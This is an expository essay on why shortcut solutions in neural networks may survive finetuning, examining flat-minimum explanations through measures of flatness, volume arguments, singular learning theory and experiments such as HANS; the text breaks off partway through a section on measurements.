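# Flat minima and the persistence of shortcut solutions when neural networks are finetuned

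## Background: shortcuts, finetuning and the loss surface

A shortcut solution, or shortcut, is a way of predicting the right answer that relies on an incidental correlation in a neural network's training data and fails when that correlation no longer holds. For example, an image classifier can recognize cows by detecting grass, then fail on a cow on a beach. People often try to remove a shortcut by finetuning the network, which means training it further on other data. This sometimes works, but the network may still use the shortcut afterwards, in which case the shortcut is entrenched.

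One explanation for why shortcuts often survive finetuning is that they lie in a wide, flat region of the loss surface, which finetuning rarely leaves. The main rival explanation is that the finetuning data may contain nothing that contradicts the shortcut, so training doesn't push the network away from it.

### Training and the loss surface

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. From an input $x$ and weights $w$ it computes a prediction $f(x; w)$. The loss $\ell$ measures how bad that prediction is: close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct label $y$, large when the network is confidently wrong. Averaging over a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples gives the training loss:

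$$L(w; D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w; D)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, which makes the path noisy. This version is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

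Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large, general dataset. Finetuning takes the weights from an earlier round and trains them further on a smaller dataset, usually with a small learning rate. A network can go through several rounds of finetuning, and it can pick up a shortcut in any of them.

The loss surface is the training loss as a function of all the weights, for a given dataset. It can be pictured as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height of the ground there. A minimum is a point where no small change to the weights reduces the loss, though in experiments researchers usually accept any weights whose loss is below some small threshold. A basin is a region of low-loss weights from which training leads back to the same kind of solution. A minimum is flat if the loss rises little when the weights move a short distance away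 and sharp if it rises a lot, but this difference is hard to quantify.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many known failures of neural networks as cases of shortcut learning. Its toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing on pictures without it, so it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.

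We can distinguish the intended solution from a shortcut on the basis of human purposes. The intended solution keeps working when the incidental correlation is broken, and here that solution uses shape. An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut, because its data come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlation. Such data are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Exposing a shortcut takes data that differ systematically from the training data, called out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data.

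### The running example: word overlap

In natural language inference, a system takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis. The standard training set is MultiNLI, or MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed crowdworkers a sentence from a source such as a government report, a novel or a telephone call, and asked for three new sentences: one definitely correct given the original (labelled entailment), one that might be correct (neutral), and one definitely incorrect (contradiction). The training set has 392,702 pairs.

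McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were passing this test with a crude rule that outputs "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The rule is right when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It is wrong when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", because it still outputs "entailment". Training on MNLI does little to discourage the rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A network could handle these with a second crude rule about the word "not", which would leave only 128 contradicting pairs in a training set of nearly 393,000.

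To find out what networks did, they built a test set called HANS from sentence templates. Half of its pairs agree with the overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it, and half contradict it. One of the networks they tested, the pretrained language model BERT, scored about 84 percent on MNLI after being finetuned on it. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), it scored 0 percent, where guessing would give 50. Crowdworkers averaged 76 percent on a sample of HANS, and their errors fell about evenly on both kinds of pair, so the sentences are somewhat tricky for people too, but people don't fail in the way the overlap rule would predict. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that how badly BERT fails varies between training runs.

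A lack of grammatical information probably does not explain BERT's failure. Earlier work had found that the same pretrained model does well at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the network most likely contained the relevant information, but that the MNLI examples did not show how it bears on inference.

The cue is the input feature that a shortcut relies on, which in this example is word overlap. A counterexample is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as the pair with judge and lawyer swapped, labelled as non-entailment. Cue-free data are finetuning data without the cue, such as the premise "The actor paid the judge" with the hypothesis "Money changed hands". The overlap rule makes no prediction for that pair, so training on it neither favours nor penalizes the rule.

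Only about 0.6 percent of the pairs in MNLI's training set have complete overlap, so it seems unlikely that BERT learned the strict rule that complete overlap means entailment from those pairs alone. It is more plausible that BERT learned a graded version, in which more overlap counts as more evidence for entailment. If so, even a pair with little overlap is some evidence for or against the shortcut, and data completely free of the cue are easier to find in artificial images than in text.

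McCoy and colleagues also tried a remedy. They added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, about 8 percent of the size of MNLI, to the training data and trained the networks again. Most of them, including BERT, then did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. Because the networks met the counterexamples alongside the rest of MNLI, before any overlap rule had become established, the experiment tested whether such pairs prevent a shortcut, not whether they remove one already in use. The remedy could also introduce new shortcuts. When the researchers withheld the passive sentences whose correct label was entailment but kept those whose correct label was non-entailment, BERT scored 0 percent on the withheld ones, apparently because it had learned to predict non-entailment whenever the premise was passive.

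### The geometric account as four claims

The geometric explanation is easier to test in pieces:

1. Training reaches the simple shortcut before it reaches the intended solution.
2. The shortcut lies in a flatter, wider region of the loss surface than the intended solution does.
3. Finetuning tends to stay in the region where it starts.
4. Therefore, the flatter the region around a shortcut, the harder the shortcut is to remove.

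The least controversial claim is that training favours simple solutions. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to SGD's bias towards simple functions and to the usual classification loss, which does little to drive further learning once a network has found one simple predictor that works. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested the preference in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They built training sets of simple drawn shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then checked which cue a trained network followed when the cues disagreed. Three quite different kinds of network all followed colour by a wide margin. As a rough measure of simplicity, they looked for the smallest network that could learn to label by each cue. Colour required about 1,200 weights and shape about 17,600, while even their largest network, with 273,000, could not learn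 orientation. These results show which cue a network ends up using, but the claim that training finds the simple cue first needs evidence about the course of training.

In the same paper, Scimeca and colleagues report that the loss surface is flatter and wider around colour-based solutions than around orientation-based ones. Simplicity and flatness go together in their experiments, so it will be hard to tell which of the two explains why shortcuts persist through finetuning.

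The idea that finetuning keeps a network in the same region of the loss surface comes from a different line of research. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that a finetuned network often remains linearly connected to the network it came from, meaning that there is no loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. They argue that finetuning on clean data may therefore leave a network's reliance on a spurious cue intact.

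Claim 4 is the new part of the account, but it does not follow from claims 1 to 3 alone. It also assumes that flatness is why finetuning stays in the region. A small learning rate and a short run would keep the weights close to their starting point even in a sharp region, and so would data that do not push the network away from the shortcut. The decisive test would be to take two networks that use the same shortcut, one in a flatter region than the other, and compare them after the same finetuning on the same data.

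### New data, new surface

The picture of a valley that holds the weights in place leaves out something important. The loss surface belongs to a dataset, and finetuning replaces the dataset. Suppose training on $D_{\text{old}}$ has ended at shortcut weights $w_s$, so that the gradient of $L(w_s; D_{\text{old}})$ is close to zero. The first step of finetuning is then

$$w_s \leftarrow w_s - \eta\, \nabla L(w_s; D_{\text{new}})$$

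and the old loss does not appear in it at all. If the new data contain many swapped judges and lawyers, a network that follows the overlap rule is confidently wrong on them, the new loss is high and its gradient is large. The spot that was the floor of a wide valley on the old surface is a hillside on the new one. If the new data are cue-free, there may be hardly any slope in the directions that would change how the network treats overlap, and the shortcut survives whether its old region was flat or sharp.

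A dataset's solution set is the set of all weights with zero loss on it. Scimeca and colleagues prove that the solution set of two datasets combined is the intersection of their separate solution sets, because an average of non-negative losses is zero only if every loss is zero. A shortcut that fits MNLI-like data perfectly is in the solution set of those data. Adding counterexamples removes every such shortcut from the set, however large a volume of weights it occupied, but adding cue-free data may not exclude any of them.

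Flatness on the original data may still matter during finetuning. The old and new loss surfaces may be similar when the datasets are, and if the finetuning mix includes some of the original data, the old loss becomes part of the new one. But flatness on the original data does not by itself keep the weights where they are, so an argument for claim 4 has to explain how that flatness carries over to the new loss surface.

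### Flat minima as a virtue

Researchers first looked for flat minima because they wanted them, so it is historically odd to see flatness treated as an obstacle. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, presented an algorithm that searches for large connected regions where the error stays roughly constant. *Flat Minima* (1997) gives the full argument for preferring such regions. Many weights at a flat minimum can be off by a fair amount without harm, so they take fewer digits to write down than the weights at a sharp minimum, which have to be exactly right. Each doubling of the tolerance on a weight saves one bit. A network with a short description is in that sense simple, and by the principle of minimum description length (a formal version of Occam's razor), simple networks should overfit less.

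Their experiments supported this on a small scale. In one, networks learned from 200 noisy points to tell which side of a line a point lay on. The noise makes an error rate of at least 9.27 percent unavoidable. Ten networks with ordinary training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit. Ten with the flat-minimum search, starting from the same weights, ended at most 0.25 points above it, and the search had switched off every hidden unit but one.

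The idea is still in use. In *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, Takeishi (2026) seeks flat minima to keep the neural part of a scientific model simple. The method is a variant of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a model by minimizing the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. However, the 2017 paper *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* argues that most notions of flatness are problematic for deep networks and cannot directly explain why these networks generalize.

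Flatness could both help generalization and make shortcuts harder to remove, because "generalization" here means doing well on new data from the same source, which a shortcut does. BERT's 84 percent on unseen MNLI pairs is good generalization in this sense, and the overlap rule is simple. Scimeca and colleagues similarly note that a bias towards simple solutions is often safe when the test data resemble the training data, but can do harm when the simple cue stops being reliable. A method that reliably finds flat, simple solutions could therefore reliably find the overlap rule and, if claim 4 is right, make it harder to remove.

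## How flatness is measured, and how it relates to simplicity

A shortcut can be flatter than the intended solution on one measure and sharper on another. Two minima may also differ in measured flatness partly for reasons unrelated to which cue the network uses, so it is important to know what affects each measure.

### Five measures of flatness

Let $w^*$ be a minimum and $\delta$ a small change to the weights. The slope at a minimum is zero, so the rise in loss depends on the second derivatives:

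$$L(w^* + \delta) - L(w^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For a network with $d$ weights, $H$ has $d$ eigenvalues, $h_1 \ge h_2 \ge \dots \ge h_d$, each of which is the curvature along one of $d$ perpendicular directions. Moving a distance $r$ along direction $i$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} h_i r^2$.

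The largest eigenvalue, $h_1$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes it as a common working measure of flatness. The Hessian trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H) = \sum_i h_i$, adds up the curvature in every direction. The two measures can disagree about which of two minima is flatter. Suppose one minimum has a single eigenvalue of 10 and another has a thousand eigenvalues of 0.1, with all other eigenvalues zero. The first is sharper by largest eigenvalue (10 against 0.1) but flatter by trace (10 against 100).

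Computing a full Hessian is very expensive for a large network, so researchers often perturb the weights and measure the loss directly. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight, the average rise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w^* + \delta)\big] - L(w^*) \approx \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The worst-case rise within a radius $\rho$ follows the steepest direction instead:

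$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} L(w^* + \delta) - L(w^*) \approx \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\, h_1$$

SAM minimizes $\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} L(w + \delta)$, which is the loss at $w$ plus the largest rise in loss within distance $\rho$. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so each SAM update takes one step uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

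The fifth measure is the distance to the edge of the basin, defined as the distance $r(u)$ that the weights can move in a direction $u$ before the loss rises by a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. In the quadratic approximation, $r(u) = \sqrt{2\epsilon / (u^\top H u)}$, but measuring the distance directly also works where that approximation fails, for example where a flat floor ends in a steep wall.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, find such distances by binary search and use them to estimate the volume of the region around a network. The volume is proportional to the average of $r(u)^d$ over all directions. With millions of weights, almost every random direction includes a little of the steep ones and soon reaches the edge of the region, while the few directions in which the region extends very far account for nearly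 all of the volume. Plain random sampling therefore gives an estimate that is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, but they do not know how close the improved estimate is to the true volume.

Finetuning does not move the weights in a random direction, and a basin can be narrow in most directions but wide in the one finetuning takes, or the reverse.

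### Rescaling the weights changes the curvature

The main objection to these measures comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, and a network with two weights is enough to see it. The network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, so it predicts $abx$. Its only training example has $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and its loss is

$$L(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$$

Every pair with $ab = 1$ is a minimum, and all these minima compute the same function. The Hessian at such a point is

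$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues $a^2 + b^2$ and 0. The minimum at $a = b = 1$ has a trace of 2, and the one at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ has a trace of 100.01. All five measures rank the second as sharper:

| Measure | $a = b = 1$ | $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Average rise, noise of 0.01 per weight | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
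| Worst-case rise within radius 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Distance to the nearest point with loss 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The same trick works in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into a layer of ReLUs by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 does not change the network's function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* proves that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. Measuring volume does not avoid the problem, because the valley of equivalent weights is infinitely long, so every minimum counts as infinitely flat. Scherlis and Belrose get a finite volume by weighting each point by its probability under the distribution used to initialize the weights.

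The objection matters less when two networks are trained the same way. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, rescaled the weights of networks partway through training and found that the flatness soon returned to a more typical value. Researchers can also correct for scale by multiplying each curvature by the square of its weight, which gives $a^2 b^2 + b^2 a^2 = 2$ at both minima above. Zhang and colleagues point out that existing corrections protect against rescaling a whole layer but can still fail when single neurons are rescaled.

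The objection concerns flatness as an explanation of generalization, and generalization depends only on the function the network computes. Finetuning changes the weights, so their scale can affect whether a shortcut persists. Suppose the two-weight network outputs 1 on a new example whose target is 2, and the learning rate is 0.001. One gradient step raises the output to about 1.002 in the flat network and about 1.1 in the sharp one. The sharp network's output changes 50 times as much, which is the ratio of the two traces.

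This is a case of claim 4 from the geometric account, since the flatter network is harder to change. However, both networks compute the same function, so the difference comes entirely from how the weights are scaled. It gives no reason to expect a shortcut to be flatter than the intended solution.

### Confident predictions look flat

Confidence affects curvature too. Take a logistic classifier with a single weight $w$ on a cue, where the cue equals 1 whenever it is present. For an example with the cue and the matching label, the margin $m$ (the score in favour of the correct label) is simply $w$. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its curvature is

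$$\frac{d^2 \ell}{dw^2} = p\,(1 - p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. At a margin of 3, $p$ is 95.3 percent and the curvature is 0.0452. Doubling the weight raises the margin to 6 and $p$ to 99.75 percent, and the curvature drops to 0.00247. That is about 18 times flatter, and the classifier makes exactly the same decisions as before. The loss falls by almost the same factor, from 0.0486 to 0.0025, so at high confidence the curvature adds little to what the loss already shows.

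This could easily make shortcuts look flat. A network that learns an easy cue early can spend the rest of training becoming more confident, while one that relies on a harder feature has less time for this. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They note that the loss can still vary among weights that classify every training example correctly, and they found that flatness changes substantially from one pass through the data to the next. A fair comparison between a shortcut and an intended solution should therefore match the two networks on training loss or margin.

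The 18-fold difference also overstates how much harder the confident shortcut is to remove. A counterexample has the same cue with the opposite label, and the gradient of its loss with respect to $w$ is $p$, which is close to 1 for both classifiers, so each weight falls at a nearly constant speed. Under continuous gradient descent, the time to reach zero is proportional to $m + 1 - e^{-m}$. This is 3.95 for the first classifier and 7.00 for the second, so the confident shortcut takes about 1.8 times as long to unlearn.

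Curvature predicted the speed of change exactly in the two-weight network and badly here. The reason is that the Hessian mixes two quantities. For a network with a single output $f$ that fits its data well,

$$H \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell''(f_i)\, \nabla f_i \nabla f_i^\top$$

The gradient $\nabla f_i$ measures how sensitive the output is to the weights, and also determines how fast finetuning can change the output on similar inputs. The factor $\ell''(f_i)$ is the curvature of the loss function itself. It mostly reflects how confident the network is on the old data, so it no longer applies when finetuning replaces those data. A measure of flatness would have to separate these two factors to predict persistence.

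### Regularized networks can be sharper and better

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) argues that sharpness mainly reflects how complex the learned function is. In small artificial tasks, moving two classes closer together required the network to place the boundary more precisely. The minima could then become sharper even when the network still classified new points perfectly.

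They then trained several kinds of image classifier with and without three common aids to generalization: weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero; data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images; and SAM. They assessed flatness using the average rise over 100 perturbations and two measures designed not to change when whole layers are rescaled. One of these, relative flatness, combines the curvature in the network's last layer with the size of that layer's weights.

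Networks trained with the aids typically ended at sharper minima than networks trained without them, but they often generalized better and gave more reliable confidence estimates. Flatter networks tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance when trained without any aid, but not when trained with augmentation and SAM. The aids may lead to sharper minima partly because they tend to stop a network from becoming extremely confident on its training data, and lower confidence raises the curvature.

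If Mason-Williams and colleagues are right, a crude shortcut should often be flatter than an intended solution that needs a finely placed boundary. This agrees with claim 2. But they also found that SAM can leave a network sharper on some measures, so an experiment that uses SAM to flatten a shortcut would have to check that the shortcut did become flatter.

### Simple functions take up more of weight space

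Two theoretical arguments connect flatness with simplicity. The volume argument starts by choosing a network's weights at random and looking at which function the network then computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, take an upper bound on the probability of each function $f$ from algorithmic information theory:

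$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f) + b}$$

$K(f)$ is the descriptive complexity of $f$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so researchers use the length of a compressed description instead. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network's architecture but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, the bound is about a million times lower for a function that takes 20 more bits to describe.

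The bound comes from a coding argument. If a network computes $f$ with probability $P(f)$ under random weights, a code that gives shorter names to more frequent functions can name $f$ in about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. Anyone who knows the rule that turns weights into functions can decode this name, and the rule is also short to describe. The name and the rule together therefore give a short description of any frequent function, so a function without a short description must be rare.

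This leaves open whether any function is frequent at all, because random weights could produce every function equally often. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. In a sample of ten billion random networks, some functions appeared many times, and all the frequent ones were simple. If every function were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly have contained no repeats, because there are $2^{128}$ (roughly $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions on seven binary inputs. They estimate that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

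Even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, the bias might be too weak to matter, because there are far more complex functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, 2023) found that the bias and the difference in numbers roughly cancel. The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$ and the probability of each one shrinks like $2^{-K}$, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. They weakened the bias by using a different type of unit and drawing larger initial weights. Networks trained by SGD from that starting distribution did significantly worse on simple targets, which is good evidence that the bias affects trained networks as well as random ones.

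Volume and flatness are related but not the same. In the seven-input network, Zhang and colleagues found that functions with more volume also tended to have flatter minima, and the function that always gives the same answer had the flattest. With some variants of SGD, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, flatness no longer correlated with generalization on image data, but volume still did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that flatness is an imperfect local measure of volume, since even a large region can contain sharp spots.

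Scherlis and Belrose measured, in larger networks, the volume of nearby weight settings that leave the network's predictions almost unchanged. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they put the chance of random initial weights landing in this region at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The volume shrank throughout training as the model learned more. They also trained an image classifier to do badly on a set of held-out images. Its final volume was smaller than a normally trained classifier's, but for much of training it had been larger, apparently because this classifier learned more slowly. A large volume can therefore mean either that a network has found a simple solution or that it hasn't learned much yet.

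When a simple shortcut and a complex intended solution both fit the training data, the volume argument implies that a search from random weights is much more likely to find the shortcut. But finetuning starts from weights that already implement the shortcut, and the argument can't be used to estimate how likely finetuning is to move the network away from it.

### A Bayesian learner trades accuracy for simplicity

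The other argument comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weights give the same function. It concerns a Bayesian learner, which doesn't settle on one set of weights but gives every set a probability. After $n$ examples, that probability is proportional to the prior probability of the weights times $e^{-nL(w)}$. A region of weight space can therefore have a high total probability because its best weights fit very well or because a great many of its weights fit nearly as well. The two enter through a quantity called the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the region's total before normalization:

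$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The learner prefers the region with the lower free energy. $L$ is the loss per example at the region's minimum, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define $\lambda$ by how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weights with a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then in the simplest case

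$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0$$

For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. For the loss $w_1^2$, where the second weight has no effect, $\lambda$ is ½. An ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ can be read as an effective number of dimensions, or roughly the number of weights that the solution constrains. It need not be a whole number. Lau and colleagues give the example $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is so flat around the origin that $\lambda$ is ¼ and the effective number of dimensions is ½.

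The term $\lambda \log n$ follows from the same scaling. After $n$ examples, only weights with excess loss of about $1/n$ or less keep much of their probability. Their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda \log n$.

Rescaling does not affect $\lambda$. In the two-weight network, the loss depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their product, so there is one effective direction and $\lambda$ is ½ at both minima, although their traces are 2 and 100.01. Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables.

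Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the formula to a choice between a simple solution that fits slightly worse and a complex one that fits better. They are concerned with AI systems that learn a simplified version of what their designers wanted, and they explicitly describe such simplifications as shortcuts. Let the shortcut cost $\Delta L$ more per example and have a coefficient lower by $\Delta\lambda$. The Bayesian learner prefers the shortcut as long as

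$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

Suppose that the shortcut's loss is 0.01 nats higher per example (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) and that its $\lambda$ is lower by 50. The right-hand side is then 5,000, and the learner prefers the shortcut up to roughly 54,500 examples. At 10,000 examples, the shortcut's total loss is 100 nats higher, but its simplicity advantage is about 460 nats. At 100,000 examples, its total loss is 1,000 nats higher and its simplicity advantage is only about 576 nats, so the learner prefers the intended solution.

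If the shortcut fits the training data as well as the intended solution does, $\Delta L$ is zero and the crossover never happens. More data of the same kind strengthens the preference for the shortcut, because $\log n$ grows.

The overlap rule in MNLI is somewhere between these two cases. At MNLI's size of 392,702 pairs, a difference of 50 in $\lambda$ amounts to about 644 nats. Suppose a network using the rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 percent on each of the 128 counterexamples that a second rule about "not" can't handle. Each one adds about 5 nats to its loss, or 640 in all, so the two solutions are almost tied. The 50 and the 0.7 percent are invented, but they show how a handful of counterexamples in a huge dataset can fail to outweigh a modest difference in complexity. At the same rate, the 30,000 added pairs in McCoy and colleagues' remedy would add 150,000 nats to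 the rule's loss.

Measuring $\lambda$ in a real network is harder. Lau and colleagues estimate it by moving the weights with noisy gradient steps and a pull back towards the minimum, then multiplying the average rise in loss by $n / \log n$. When they trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimate fell and test accuracy rose, even though most of the training losses were nearly zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the coefficient as a way to tell apart models with similar training losses.

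The estimate does not have the full invariance of $\lambda$, because the pull toward the minimum depends on the scale of the weights. Confident predictions can also distort the estimate by making the curvature very low in some directions. In those directions, the pull is the main thing holding the weights in place, so the loss hardly rises and the directions count for less than they should.

### Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner

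Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the weights SGD finds need not be the most probable ones for a Bayesian learner. Their working hypothesis is that the solutions SGD finds change over training steps in the same way that the most probable Bayesian solutions change with more examples. They cite one supporting case, in which small networks similar to language models learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated $\lambda$, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one.

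Mingard and colleagues report that, for many datasets and architectures, SGD finds each function about as often as it would turn up if we randomly sampled networks that fit the training data. Their training runs start from random weights and stop at zero training error, so the comparisons don't cover finetuning.

Within a single basin, gradient descent does not match the Bayesian distribution, as Scherlis and Belrose show for a quadratic loss. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the Bayesian distribution has a width proportional to $1/\sqrt{h}$, while gradient descent run for a time $t$ shrinks the initial spread by a factor of $e^{-ht}$. If one direction has curvature 1 and another has curvature 0.01, the Bayesian distribution is 10 times wider along the second. After gradient descent has run for $t = 10$, 0.005 percent of the initial spread remains along the first direction and 90 percent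 along the second, a ratio of about 20,000. Scherlis and Belrose therefore think the strict version of the Bayesian hypothesis is probably false, but they find it reasonable to suppose that SGD's probability of ending up in a basin is roughly proportional to the basin's volume.

During finetuning, a Bayesian learner's posterior spreads out along a flat direction, but gradient descent leaves the weights almost where they started along it. A shortcut therefore survives if the new loss surface is flat in the directions that implement it.

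A true Bayesian learner would also have no entrenched shortcuts in this sense. Its final probabilities depend on all the examples it has seen but not on their order, so it doesn't matter when the counterexamples appear. Finetuning, by contrast, usually drops the old data and keeps only the weights they produced. The free-energy formula can explain why the first round of training favors a shortcut, but not why the order of training should make that shortcut hard to remove.

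### A proof that flatness leads to simplicity

For one kind of network, there is a proof about gradient descent itself. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, study label-noise SGD, which adds fresh random noise to the training labels at every step. Their network has two layers, and its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi(\theta_j^\top x)$$

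Here $\theta_j$ holds the weights into neuron $j$, $\phi$ is the function that each neuron applies to its input, and the weights out of the neurons stay fixed at 1. With squared loss and a small enough learning rate, they prove that label-noise SGD first fits the data, then moves among the weights that fit until it reaches the smallest possible Hessian trace. At that point every neuron receives the same input $\phi^{-1}(y_i/m)$ on training example $i$, so the network contains $m$ copies of one linear feature.

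The noise causes the drift because it keeps shaking the weights, and a shaken network has a higher average loss where the trace is larger. The reason that the flattest solution is a single repeated feature takes only a little algebra. Write $z_{ij} = \theta_j^\top x_i$ for the input to neuron $j$ on example $i$, and scale every $x_i$ to length 1. For weights that fit the data exactly, the trace is

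$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = 2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi'(z_{ij})^2$$

The neurons' outputs on example $i$ must add up to $y_i$. Minimizing the trace under that constraint requires $\phi''(z_{ij})$ to be the same for every neuron. If the third derivative of $\phi$ is positive, $\phi''$ takes each value only once, so all the $z_{ij}$ for that example must be equal. For instance, suppose $\phi(z) = z^3$ and two neurons must together output 2 on a single example. The trace is 36 if each neuron contributes 1, and about 45 if one neuron produces the entire output.

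The proof requires strong assumptions. The first and third derivatives of $\phi$ must be positive, as they are for $z^3 + z$, with the pure cube as a special case. The much more common ReLU doesn't meet this condition. The inputs must also be linearly independent, so each needs at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, whereas large text datasets have far more examples than dimensions. The required number of steps grows with the inverse square of the learning rate. In experiments with more examples than dimensions, Gatmiry and colleagues found that the neurons' features formed a few clusters instead of one, which suggests that a similar result holds more widely.

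Even under its assumptions, the theorem doesn't favour a shortcut over an intended solution. It fixes the input to every neuron on every training example, and in a space with that many dimensions, exactly one combination of the training inputs produces those values. That combination may put weight on the cue, on the features that the intended solution needs, or on both. "Simple" here means that all the neurons use the same feature, and that feature may either work or fail on new data.

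## Measurements of flatness around shortcut solutions

Claim 2 of the geometric account is that a shortcut lies in a flatter, wider region of the loss surface than the intended solution. Testing this requires networks that clearly rely on one cue or another, which ordinary training rarely produces because most networks settle on the same easy cue. The two most detailed studies therefore train a separate network for each cue. However, they mainly compare shortcuts with one another, so they show whether easier shortcuts are flatter but give only indirect evidence about how a shortcut compares with an intended solution.

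### Four cues that work equally well

Scimeca and colleagues used images of drawn shapes in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predict the label during training but indicate different labels in the test images. With three classes, a network that always classifies by colour scores 100 percent when the test labels are based on colour and 33.3 percent, the same as guessing, when they are based on any of the other features.

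A plain feedforward network, a vision transformer and a small convolutional network (ResNet20) were each trained ten times, starting from different random weights. The first two scored near 100 percent on colour and near 33 percent on every other cue. ResNet20 also relied mainly on colour, but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the main cue.

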